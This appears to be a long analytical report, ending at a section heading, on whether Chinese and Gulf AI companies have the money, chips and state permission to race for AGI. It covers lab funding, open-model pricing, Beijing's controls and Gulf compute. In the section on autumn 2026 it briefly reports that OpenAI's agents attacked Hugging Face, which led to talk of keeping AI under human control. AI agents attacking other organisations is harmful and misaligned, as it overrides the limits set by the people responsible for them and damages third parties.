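Tencent's capex reached 81.4 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2026, up from 59 billion in the June quarter. Both figures understate its spending. In the June quarter, Tencent also made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments, which it counted in operating cash flow, so it actually spent nearly twice its reported capex.

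ByteDance has raised its budget faster than anyone. *China's Tech Giants Race To Close AI Capex Gap With US Rivals* (Malik, 2025) reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend $23 billion in 2026. Moody's now puts the plan at up to $70 billion, about half the average for the six American companies. ByteDance earned $20 billion in profit in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it can't pay for the plan from profits alone, and AI spending is already reducing those profits.

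The large firms still have room to borrow. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Moody's, says that Chinese cloud companies hold more cash than debt and have borrowed cautiously. By comparison, five American companies raised a net $163 billion from debt in the first half of 2026. China's small use of bonds, which Wright treats as a weakness, also means that its biggest companies have so far made little use of one of the main ways to pay for data centres.

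The specialist labs have no other business to fund them, but they have raised money quickly. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to 凤凰网. DeepSeek's first outside round raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.5 billion). *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026), which summarises The New York Times' reporting, reports a further $15 billion round backed by Tencent and the battery maker CATL, and a total for DeepSeek of more than $20 billion.

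That second round makes Liang's complaint in May, that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train the largest models, partly out of date.

American labs still raise far more. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 raised over $80 billion, about three times what the four Chinese labs raised in total from January to August.

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in early January 2026, as Epoch AI notes, and had to publish their accounts. Fortune (2026) reports that MiniMax had revenue of $79 million in 2025 and an adjusted loss of $250 million, while Zhipu's revenue was about $105 million. Zhipu lost nearly $700 million, according to Antena 3's *Nici măcar giganţii AI ai Chinei nu-şi dau seama*. Zhipu planned to spend most of the proceeds of its listing on improving its models, mainly by buying chips. The listing didn't quickly solve its compute problem, though. Within weeks it was looking for partners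 to share computing power with, and it apologised to users who had complained.

Raising money on the stock market has since become harder. The STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, fell 43% between late July and November. The fall is especially dangerous for the labs because their valuations had been so high relative to their revenue. Rhodium values Zhipu at 46 times its annual recurring revenue, Moonshot at 50 times and DeepSeek at 163 times, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic.

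But DeepSeek raised $15 billion while the market was falling. Its backers may have had reasons to invest besides selling their shares at a profit, since Tencent uses DeepSeek's model in WeChat. If its other backers have similar reasons, a weak market would hurt Moonshot and MiniMax before it hurt DeepSeek.

The state has plenty of money but mostly invests it in hardware. State funds provided about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026. State-backed investors provided 47% of the investment in chips and servers, and banks, most of them state-owned, provided another 14%. Wright expects Beijing to remain reluctant to fund frontier labs directly, according to TVN24's *Chińskiej AI przybywa klientów ale to Amerykanie pokazują jak tą technologię komercjalizować*. However, Mint's *The brains who powered China’s surprising AI leap* reports that Beijing supports AI developers through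 a national fund and has relaxed the rules for start-ups that want to sell shares.

The state might provide more of the money. Caixin Global (2026) summarises a commentary that argues private firms invest too little in AI because most of the benefit goes to others. Cheng makes a similar point in China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race*, and thinks state banks and investment funds can supply the "patient capital" that markets won't.

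Bank loans are large enough to matter. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* puts outstanding bank loans to small and medium-sized technology companies at 3.27 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, more than three times this year's AI capex. But loans suit data centres better than training runs, because a bank can rent out or sell a data centre's machines if the borrower fails, while a failed training run leaves it with nothing to sell.

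Foreign investors used to take some of that risk. Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, writes that deals involving foreign investors made up 54.8% of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 and about 20% in 2023. Wang blames the withdrawal on US-China tensions and says American limits on investment in Chinese AI sped it up. Selling China more chips wouldn't by itself bring those investors back.

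### Why popular models earn so little

When a firm publishes an open-weight model, anyone with suitable machines can sell access to it, so the firm has to compete with companies that paid nothing to train it. 张, summarising research by Epoch AI, describes how this happened to Zhipu.

Zhipu put GLM-5.3 Flash on the marketplace OpenRouter at half price on 26 August 2026 and released the weights the same day. Other companies began offering the model within hours, and twelve were offering it a day later. By 15 September there were 26, eight of which charged less than Zhipu. Over those 20 days, Zhipu's share of the model's traffic fell from 88% to 22%. Its daily traffic fell by 70%, although total use of the model rose by 17%.

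The case casts doubt on Liang's belief that DeepSeek's customers hardly react to price. They may accept a higher price for its model in general, but a customer who can get the same model elsewhere has little reason to pay DeepSeek extra. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what people spend on using its models.

Price wars add to the problem. According to Rhodium, most leading Chinese models cost between $0.04 and $0.50 per task, while Anthropic's best cost about $2 to $4. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, was about 26% at Zhipu and 18% at MiniMax in the first half of 2026. Rhodium estimates the margin at about 45% for DeepSeek and 65% for Anthropic.

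Consumers don't make up the difference, because Chinese firms earn less from each paying user. In the first nine months of 2025, about 6% of the people who used MiniMax's apps paid for them, slightly more than ChatGPT's 5%. But a subscription to Zhipu's chatbot costs 79 yuan, or about $12, while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20.

Some firms are trying to earn more from their open models. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to sign a separate agreement before it sells access to the model. Moonshot reportedly wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3. The licence may be hard to enforce, because an automated process produces the weights and American copyright law generally requires a human author. Zhipu already has a revenue-sharing deal with Amazon.

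A firm could also close its models, as Alibaba has done with its best one. But a closed model has to be good enough for customers to choose it over the free ones other Chinese firms publish, and this competition limits what any firm can charge.

### Would money still be short if chips weren't?

Negative cash flow on its own doesn't show that Chinese firms are running out of money. The combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026, and they kept building. OpenAI and Anthropic also spent far more than they earned for years before the revenue came.

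Chinese AI firms' revenue is growing quickly too. Zhipu's annual recurring revenue rose from $74 million in January 2026 to $1.6 billion in August. Firms may also be able to charge more for better models. Fortune (2026) reports that Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, compared with $0.87 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and $50 for Anthropic's Fable. Firms set prices for many reasons, but Moonshot evidently thinks a stronger model can partly protect it from the price war.

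But ByteDance's best return on AI may come from its video generator, Seedance, which isn't a step toward AGI. Seedance has made short online dramas much cheaper to produce, and their makers then buy advertisements on ByteDance's platforms. An industry source put that spending at up to 120 million yuan a day. If they spent the maximum every day, the total would be about $6.5 billion a year, more than ByteDance earns from selling access to its models. Higher earnings from AI would make a race for AGI easier to afford, but not more attractive.

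The strongest evidence that chips have limited Chinese firms more than money so far is that their spending has followed the supply of chips. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had 170 billion yuan of free cash flow in 2025, yet Tencent's capex declined that year because it couldn't get chips. In 2026 Chinese factories produced more chips, and capex across the industry is set to double. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, cites a Rhodium estimate that American data-centre investment was about ten times the Chinese level in 2025. The ratio is now between five and seven.

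Scarcity also makes each chip more expensive. On the second-hand marketplace Goofish, sellers ask nearly $3 million for an Nvidia DGX B300 server, about eight times the American price. That is five times what they asked at the start of 2026. This is an extreme case, because large companies mostly avoid such prices by renting abroad or buying Chinese chips, but it shows how much a firm's costs could depend on its access to chips.

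A DGX B300 server has eight chips, each roughly 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so about 65,000 of these servers would match the 1.2 million H100 equivalents that Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Excluding buildings and power, they would cost around $24 billion at the American price and nearly $200 billion at the Goofish price. ByteDance's budget is almost three times the American total, and even DeepSeek has raised nearly enough to cover it, but neither company could pay the Goofish total.

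The chip shortage may also have reduced revenue. Fortune (2026) argues that Chinese firms turned to open models because they lacked hardware, and let overseas cloud companies run them for most customers. Those companies then kept much of the revenue. With more chips, a Chinese lab could serve more customers itself and keep its best models closed. It would still face low prices at home and a dozen domestic competitors, which would also have more chips.

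The present shortage of money therefore results largely from the shortage of chips, at least for the few firms that matter most. If Nvidia could sell freely in China, ByteDance could pay for one serious attempt at AGI, Alibaba and Tencent probably could too, and DeepSeek might be able to after another funding round like its last.

Wright's argument is stronger for the years after that first purchase. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, a firm that spends $24 billion to reach the frontier will soon have to spend much more to stay there, even as chips improve. American labs can fund each new round of spending partly with revenue from the last. A Chinese lab that gives its models away would have to ask its investors for more money each time, and they might start asking it to build a business in return.

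## Would Beijing encourage a push for AGI, or restrain it?

There is no public sign that Beijing has asked any company to build AGI or told one to stop trying. Its plans mostly aim to get AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. But a firm with the money for a serious attempt would still need chips, researchers and permission to release what it built, and Beijing has some control over all three. In 2026 it used that control mainly to keep technology and talent in the country.

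### The case that China isn't racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, made this case in The Wire China in the second half of 2025. They say most of China's influential policy advisers don't expect AGI soon, and see today's approach to AI as a promising step that probably won't be enough to get there. The top leaders haven't made AGI a national target, and it isn't clear that they want it. They want growth that relies less on cheap exports, and hope to get it by spreading AI through the economy.

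In 2024 Zhipu and then DeepSeek released models close to the Western frontier. The government responded by promoting AI adoption harder through a programme called AI+, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a major investment like the Manhattan Project. I find this more persuasive than their point about advisers, whose opinions date from before the models of 2026 and may have changed. The government had just learned which labs might build AGI, and if it had thought AGI was close, it could have given them chips and money. Beijing may be hiding a programme, but it would be hard to hide several hundred thousand chips in a country that is so short of them.

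The staged debate in ChinaTalk had come to a similar conclusion about policymakers in early 2025. Its Skeptic pointed out that when Xi Jinping met technology executives that February, hardware companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD got the best seats, although DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng was also there. Liang had also met Premier Li Qiang, supposedly to discuss the government's annual work report. In that report, the government then promised wider use of large models and more AI-enabled phones and computers. Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier in charge of science policy, said that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition".

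The Believer dismissed Ding's remark as diplomacy meant to avoid alarming the Americans. It may have been, but government funding followed the same priorities. When the industry ministry made "AGI" a focus of a funding round, it listed the metaverse and humanoid robots alongside it. The projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 GPUs, half as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

ChinaTalk said it would count against its verdict if the government or major investors radically centralised resources while changing their public tone. The tone has since changed somewhat, but the government has not concentrated its resources on one lab or project.

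### A term with two meanings

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI. 人工智能 is the ordinary word for artificial intelligence, and 通用 means "general" or "for general use".

If a government plan refers to AGI, the state has committed, at least in principle, to working towards it. If the plan refers only to general-purpose AI, it supports building more models like Qwen and DeepSeek, which are already general-purpose, but gives firms no official backing for anything beyond that.

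China's top leaders first used the term 通用人工智能 at a Politburo meeting in April 2023, when they stressed developing it and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. ChatGPT had come out five months earlier and people everywhere were talking about human-level AI, so the Believer thinks the leaders must have meant that. But party newspapers usually clarify such announcements, and a couple of months later a People's Daily article that referred to the meeting contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI. That contrast supports the more modest meaning. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the same newspaper about a transition from "weak AI to strong AI". "Strong AI" is much less ambiguous, but Gao was not announcing a policy.

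The State Council's August 2025 document on the AI+ programme calls for the adoption of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Particle.news' *China Elevates 'AI Plus' in Five-Year Plan With Economy-Wide Adoption Target* describes the goal more broadly, as integrating AI into 90% of the economy by 2030. Officials can meet an adoption target with cheap models that are good enough, so those whose careers depend on meeting it have little reason to wait for AGI.

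The term returned in March 2026 in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy until 2030 and includes a call to "explore development paths" for 通用人工智能. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter analysis, the term had not appeared in a major national policy document since 2023. The newsletter describes the wording as deliberately cautious because it implies neither a date nor confidence in any one method. The new plan concentrates on putting AI to productive use, whereas the previous one treated it mainly as frontier research.

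The plan's next sentence favours the modest meaning, because it calls for developing general-purpose and industry-specific models side by side and uses the same word, 通用, for "general-purpose". But the verb "explore" favours the ambitious meaning, since Chinese firms already make general-purpose models and don't need to look for a path to them. The drafters probably meant something beyond today's models, but not superintelligence or anything they expected by 2030.

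In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the five-year plan, the writer Johanna Costigan notes that the government's work report for 2026, its one-year plan, didn't mention AGI, although the five-year plan did. Costigan concludes that companies know they may talk about AGI and work on it, but that it should not become China's only approach to AI.

Other parts of the plan sound more like a race. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan, and notes military metaphors and talk of winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". But the competition is over technology in general, including chips, robots and industrial software.

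### Does the government share the AGI goal?

The main opposing view is CSET's claim that China is in a race to build AGI and that its government shares the goal. In support, *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) cites two sources, neither of which is a statement of government policy: DeepSeek's description of itself on Hugging Face, and an earlier CSET paper, cited for further examples of Chinese institutions doing AGI research.

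The rest of their report contains better evidence. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, a large state funder, published a guide to AGI research for 2025. State-funded institutes in Beijing and Wuhan also work on AGI under that name. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, believes an AI must learn by acting in a real or simulated environment. His Wuhan colleagues have built a "social simulator" in which many artificial agents interact. Hannas and colleagues think the Chinese government will extend the Wuhan project to other cities if it succeeds.

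So the state does pay for AGI research. But the ambiguity of the term 通用人工智能 affects this evidence too. Hannas and colleagues translate it in a single sentence once as "General Artificial Intelligence" and once as "AGI". The immediate aim of the platform they are describing was to bring AI into Wuhan's industry, science and commerce, which sounds more like general-purpose AI. Zhu's institute is more clearly pursuing human-like intelligence.

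The scale is also small. The Wuhan AI Computing Center, which hosts the city's best-known large model, had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024, equal to about 400 H100s if that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic. All of Wuhan's computing centres together were projected to reach 30 exaflops in 2025, or about 30,000 H100s, one and a half times the number of chips DeepSeek had in May 2026.

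The small budget suggests that Beijing is funding AGI as one line of scientific research among many. It doesn't prove a lack of ambition, because Zhu's approach is meant to need less data than large language models and might need less compute. I think the CSET report is good evidence that parts of the Chinese state are interested in AGI, but weak evidence that the national government is racing to build it.

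### What Beijing could do to a firm

China requires companies to get approval before they offer a generative model to the public. Baidu had a demonstration version of its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023, but had to wait months for the rules and then for a licence. A lab can train and test a model internally without a licence, so the requirement delays a company that mainly wants to do research less than one that wants customers.

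Controls on releasing models abroad would affect DeepSeek more, because it has promised to publish even its best ones. In July 2026 officials discussed limits on overseas access to China's top models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax then completed a registration that lets them release models openly and license them overseas. An account affiliated with state television said the controls would not cover foreigners who use a model through a website or app.

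Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought government support for open models was unlikely to weaken soon. That support hasn't disappeared, but firms may now need permission to publish them. If Beijing refused, DeepSeek would have to keep its best model to itself, or at least inside China. That would change who benefits from DeepSeek's research but wouldn't slow it.

Beijing's control over chips has a more direct effect on training. Beijing blocks H200 imports and makes Chinese chips cheaper to use. Charles Sun of Yale, also writing for DigiChina, says the finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. He adds that subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI processors. Chinese makers now have 41% of the domestic market for AI accelerators, according to figures from the research firm IDC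 cited in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.

In the H200 decision, Beijing chose to protect Huawei's market rather than let Chinese labs buy the best chips they could get. This is some of the best evidence about what its leaders believe. If they thought the next two or three years would decide who reached AGI, they would probably have put the labs' needs ahead of Huawei's. President Trump, quoted in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, explained the decision by saying "they want to develop their own". He is not a neutral source, but his explanation fits the five-year plan's emphasis on self-reliance.

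The decision could still fit a long-term push for AGI. Washington might cut off H200 sales again at any time, and a government that expects AGI in the 2030s could reasonably accept slower AI progress now in return for a secure supply of chips later. Beijing also did not stop its companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad. It evidently wants them to buy Chinese chips for data centers at home, not to have less compute. A firm that bought Huawei or T-Head chips would probably have official support, whatever it planned to use them for.

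Beijing has also restricted foreign investment in AI firms. The immediate cause was Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI agent maker that had moved from China to Singapore. Beijing ordered Meta to unwind the deal. Officials told Moonshot and StepFun to refuse American money without explicit approval, according to The Indian Express' *China to curb US investment in tech companies*. They also told ByteDance not to let existing shares be sold to American investors without clearance. Beijing has also restricted Hong Kong listings by Chinese companies registered overseas, according to Antena 3's *Beijingul va bloca investițiile SUA în companiile tehnologice chineze*. Such companies have used this structure to raise foreign capital for decades. ByteDance can manage without this money more easily than Moonshot can.

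State shareholdings could give officials a say inside AI labs. Several state-led funds invested in Zhipu in March 2025, though ChinaTalk describes the sums as similar to earlier investments. There is little public evidence that state shareholders have pushed an AI lab towards AGI or away from it.

The controls on people have grown fastest. In March 2025 the authorities advised AI executives not to visit the United States. In 2026 they began requiring some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before any trip abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times). Officials choose people for their importance to the country, whatever their rank. In September the authorities extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain executives, according to another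 Bloomberg report, relayed by InternetUA. *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that Beijing also introduced exit bans that month for people it considers a danger to industrial or technological security.

These controls make it harder for American labs to hire away a Chinese team, but they may also discourage researchers from coming home. The man who leads Tencent's AI research used to work at OpenAI. The next person considering such a move might worry that these are "one way journeys", as Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales joked to Information Age. The controls show that Beijing considers its best AI researchers strategically important. But it has treated nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies similarly for years, so we can't tell from the controls whether AGI is the reason.

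### Tolerance until something goes wrong

Alibaba has particular reason to doubt that official favour will last. In 2013 Premier Li Keqiang invited its founder, Jack Ma, to exclusive meetings and praised the company for creating jobs. In 2020 the government began its crackdown on technology firms with Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate.

Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, describes this pattern in DigiChina's collection. Regulators let a new technology grow without comprehensive rules, then intervene quickly once it causes serious and visible problems. The five-year plan now endorses this approach for emerging industries under the name "trigger-based regulation". Zhang says it helped China's internet companies in their early years and that regulators have taken a similar stance on generative AI. But she notes that sudden changes can frighten investors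 and entrepreneurs.

Under such a system, a firm could probably pursue AGI for some time without interference. The risk of interference would grow as the firm succeeded, because a more capable model can cause a larger accident and gives the firm more power, which the Party might not want in private hands. A cautious founder who anticipated this might hold back, share the firm's work with the state early, or talk less about it.

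Founders currently seem to feel free to discuss AGI. Eddie Wu has talked about it publicly, and so has DeepSeek's Gao Xi, at a conference the government helps organise, and neither seems to have suffered for it.

### A firm doesn't need a state programme

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write mostly about the Chinese state, and their conclusion should not be assumed to hold for Chinese firms, because companies can pursue AGI without state backing. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic set out to build AGI without a government programme, and they kept racing under the Trump administration of 2025, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe as more sceptical of AGI than its predecessor. High-Flyer likewise bought its 10,000 A100s in 2021 without a national AGI project.

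The lack of a Chinese Manhattan Project is therefore to be expected whether or not Chinese firms wanted to race. Some of Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's evidence even suggests that firms will have more freedom to choose. They think an April 2025 law promising private businesses stronger rights may signal a move away from state-led innovation. The new five-year plan goes further in this direction. According to Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, it gives leading companies that work on state-funded projects more freedom to choose their technical methods, their partners and how they spend the money.

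The comparison with America is limited because Beijing has far more power than Washington to stop a company it dislikes, and a ban from Beijing could affect every Chinese firm at once. In the earlier illustration, twelve firms decided independently, and the chance that at least one would race was 83%. If there were also a one-in-four chance that Beijing would stop them all, that figure would fall to about 62%. Beijing's attitude could change the forecast considerably, but mainly through what it forbids, because a Chinese firm could try to build AGI even if Beijing didn't want it for itself.

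### The change of tone in autumn 2026

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Chinese officials talked more about keeping AI under control, but they had used similar language before. In March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, said AI must "remain under the control of people". After Trump visited Beijing in May, the foreign ministry said the two countries should work together on the "development and governance" of AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports.

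In September, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Trump wanted to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and claimed that Xi liked the phrase. Beijing didn't confirm this. Its foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" and that everyone could discuss the matter further, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Two days later, the ministry's spokesman still referred to an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so a Chinese official who adopted the phrase would not be endorsing the goal of ASI.

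When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The minister had used a similar phrase in March, but this time it came from China's leader.

The clearest change is therefore in how seriously Beijing takes the risks. Xi hasn't said he wants China to reach AGI first. In a July speech, he presented China as a champion of open-source AI and said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A country that is behind has good reasons to say that, whether or not it intends to catch up. Chris McGuire, a former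 White House official, thinks that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this belief limits what the talks can achieve.

The incident channel may affect Chinese labs more than the speeches do. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says the channel would work only if each government first required its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Chinese regulators would then learn much sooner when a lab's agents had done something dangerous, and under trigger-based regulation they would be most likely to step in at that point.

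## What would firms outside both China and the United States do?

AI companies in Europe, Canada, South Korea and Japan don't need Beijing's permission to pursue AGI, and they can buy as many Nvidia chips as they can pay for. None of them has become comparable to OpenAI. (DeepMind began in London, but Google has owned it since 2014.) But they have had far less money than the American labs, so their record doesn't show what they would do with ample compute.

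Gulf companies are a better test because they have state money behind them and, since late 2025, the US government has let them buy large numbers of advanced chips.

### How much compute does the Gulf control?

G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI group, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, each received US approval in November 2025 to buy up to 35,000 advanced chips, according to Observer's *Humain CEO Tareq Amin Injects $3B Into Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). If those chips are as fast as the ones in a DGX B300 server, 35,000 of them equal about 80,000 H100s. By comparison, DeepSeek had about 20,000 chips in May 2026. A company with 80,000 H100s could train the model from the earlier worked example, which has 800 billion active parameters, in less than two months.

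The owners of G42 and Humain could decide to do this without persuading stock-market investors. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns 51% of it, and the oil company Aramco bought the other 49% for $2.6 billion, as EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026) reports.

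But both companies have promised much of their compute to tenants, many of them American. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) distinguishes the UAE-US AI Campus, a plan for 5 gigawatts of data centres, from Stargate UAE, the campus's first gigawatt. G42 is building Stargate UAE, but OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Under a preliminary agreement that Reuters reported in May 2025, the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centres in the country.

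Humain's next purchase follows a similar pattern. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that Humain plans to install up to 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems, about 27,000 chips, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American client. The other 34 are for Humain Cloud, which serves AI companies, government bodies and businesses. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that the cloud provider Nebius may take half of the first 100 megawatts at a planned site in Neom. Humain can train its own models on its own cloud, but a company preparing to race for AGI would be unlikely to promise about 60% of its next chips to a client.

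Even the chips that G42 keeps come with conditions. Since July 2026, G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 have been able to import advanced chips without individual licences. In return, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the UAE has promised to match its own build-out with investments in American AI infrastructure. It had already agreed to cut its AI ties with China. Combs (2026) reports in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* that G42 has also offered a tracking system that would let American officials check who uses its clusters.

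Unless Washington renews it, the exemption expires in April 2027 if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by then (rule quoted in Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, 2026). American export-control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause and didn't know how a company could satisfy it (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026).

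These conditions make G42's behaviour harder to interpret. If it began a training run to rival OpenAI's, American officials might well notice, and they could cut off its supply of new chips. G42's restraint could therefore come from a lack of interest in AGI or from concern about losing that supply.

The war with Iran adds a constraint that doesn't come from Washington. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and Iran's military later named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video. Reuters' sources say the Emirati authorities now want to spread the rest of the 5 gigawatts over several sites, some of them underground. Scattered sites would be better suited to serving customers than to training large models.

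Construction may also be behind schedule. *UAE unveils world's largest AI chip with 4 trillion transistors* (Saseendran, 2026) reports that in February G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, promised 200 to 500 megawatts of new capacity per quarter by the summer. In late October, The National reported that the first 200 megawatts were still expected that year and that the first phase's progress was unclear.

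### What have Gulf developers trained?

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a state research body in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. The model uses all 180 billion parameters for every token and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so training took about $3.8\times10^{24}$ FLOP. This was a serious effort for the time. TII rented the chips from Amazon.

Three years later, the Gulf's best models have used about the same amount of compute. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, released a family of six models in September 2026. Its technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), describes a flagship with 375 billion parameters, of which about 23.6 billion are active, trained on 17 trillion tokens. That comes to about $2.4\times10^{24}$ FLOP, less than Falcon 180B used. The first 6,000 chips in Humain's new order could do that much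 computation in about five days.

A smaller model in the family used more compute than the flagship. It has 32 billion parameters, all of them active, and training it on about 24 trillion tokens took an estimated $4.6\times10^{24}$ FLOP. That is half of the estimated compute for the whole family, while the flagship took about a quarter. (The estimates leave out discarded runs, the final tuning, and the compute used to generate some 10 trillion tokens of synthetic training text.) MBZUAI trained four of the models on the same data partly so that researchers could compare designs and sizes. That helps research, but a lab racing for AGI would probably have put most of the compute into its flagship.

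MBZUAI doesn't seem to lack skill. It reports that its flagship model came first or second on most agentic and coding benchmarks against four open models released around the same time, including Zhipu's GLM-5.2, but did less well on expert-level science. It also published the training data, the code and intermediate versions of each model. Eric Xing, the university's president, says the technology should be "built with the world, not kept from it", according to WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026).

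MBZUAI might not get G42's chips, though. According to Skadden's summary, Emirati government agencies, G42 and Core42 are among those exempt from licensing, but the approval for agencies doesn't cover state-owned corporations or organisations that receive government grants. The UAE's best researchers and its best supply of chips are therefore in different institutions, and a serious attempt at AGI would have to bring them together.

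Much of the remaining work in the Gulf is on Arabic. TII's Falcon-H1 Arabic models from January 2026 have 3 to 34 billion parameters, according to TII (2026). In October, MBZUAI and a partner adapted K2-Horizon into Jais 3, a family of models for Arabic dialects.

Humain's choice is more surprising. It had its own Arabic model, ALLaM 34B, which more than 120 AI specialists had worked on, according to Ata in *Saudi Arabia launches Humain Chat, its most advanced Arabic AI*. But for the much larger humain-m3, which has 428 billion parameters, it commissioned the Chinese lab MiniMax to continue training one of MiniMax's own models on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic (Humain, 2026). Humain did this even though it has access to Nvidia's best chips and MiniMax has trouble getting them. It evidently found buying a model easier than building one, which makes sense if it wants good Arabic AI soon,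 but a company trying to reach AGI would want to learn how to do the training itself.

### What the Gulf's leaders want

Xiao told the Dubai AI Festival in October 2026 that AI "can already out-think us" and will probably do most of people's thinking, according to The National's *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (2026). In response, he wants to sell computing power. He says he wants the UAE to go from exporting energy to exporting intelligence, and that American partners come to the Gulf because G42 can deliver capacity now.

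At Davos in January, he said G42 aimed to produce more than a billion AI agents that year, for work such as programming, petroleum engineering and cybersecurity. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reports his estimate that a billion agents working 12 hours a day would need about 1 gigawatt. That is two watts per working agent, while a single H100 GPU can draw 700 watts. The agents must therefore be very simple or idle most of the time.

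Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, describes his company's "obsession" as providing affordable computing to entrepreneurs, start-ups and students, according to Arab News' *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*. Humain wants 3 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034, but it prefers to sign customers before borrowing against their contracts. That approach is nearly the opposite of spending ahead of revenue, the third test of aggressive pursuit. Saudi state money reduces Humain's risk. In November 2026 a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend it up to $667 million for chips and power connections, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

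The Gulf states also invest in the American labs. Humain put $3 billion into xAI in January 2026, more than Aramco later paid for its 49% of Humain. MGX, an Emirati state-backed fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic. The Gulf states may have made some of these investments partly to get chips, so the investments don't necessarily show that they would rather back American labs than build their own. Still, Humain could have paid for a much larger training run than any the Gulf has done so far.

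The Gulf fails the second test on present evidence, because tenants have priority on much of the compute. This conclusion is uncertain mainly because many of the chips will arrive in 2027. G42 also hasn't published how it divides its own share between training and renting. A secret training programme is possible, but neither company has made AGI its public aim.

### Mistral and Cohere

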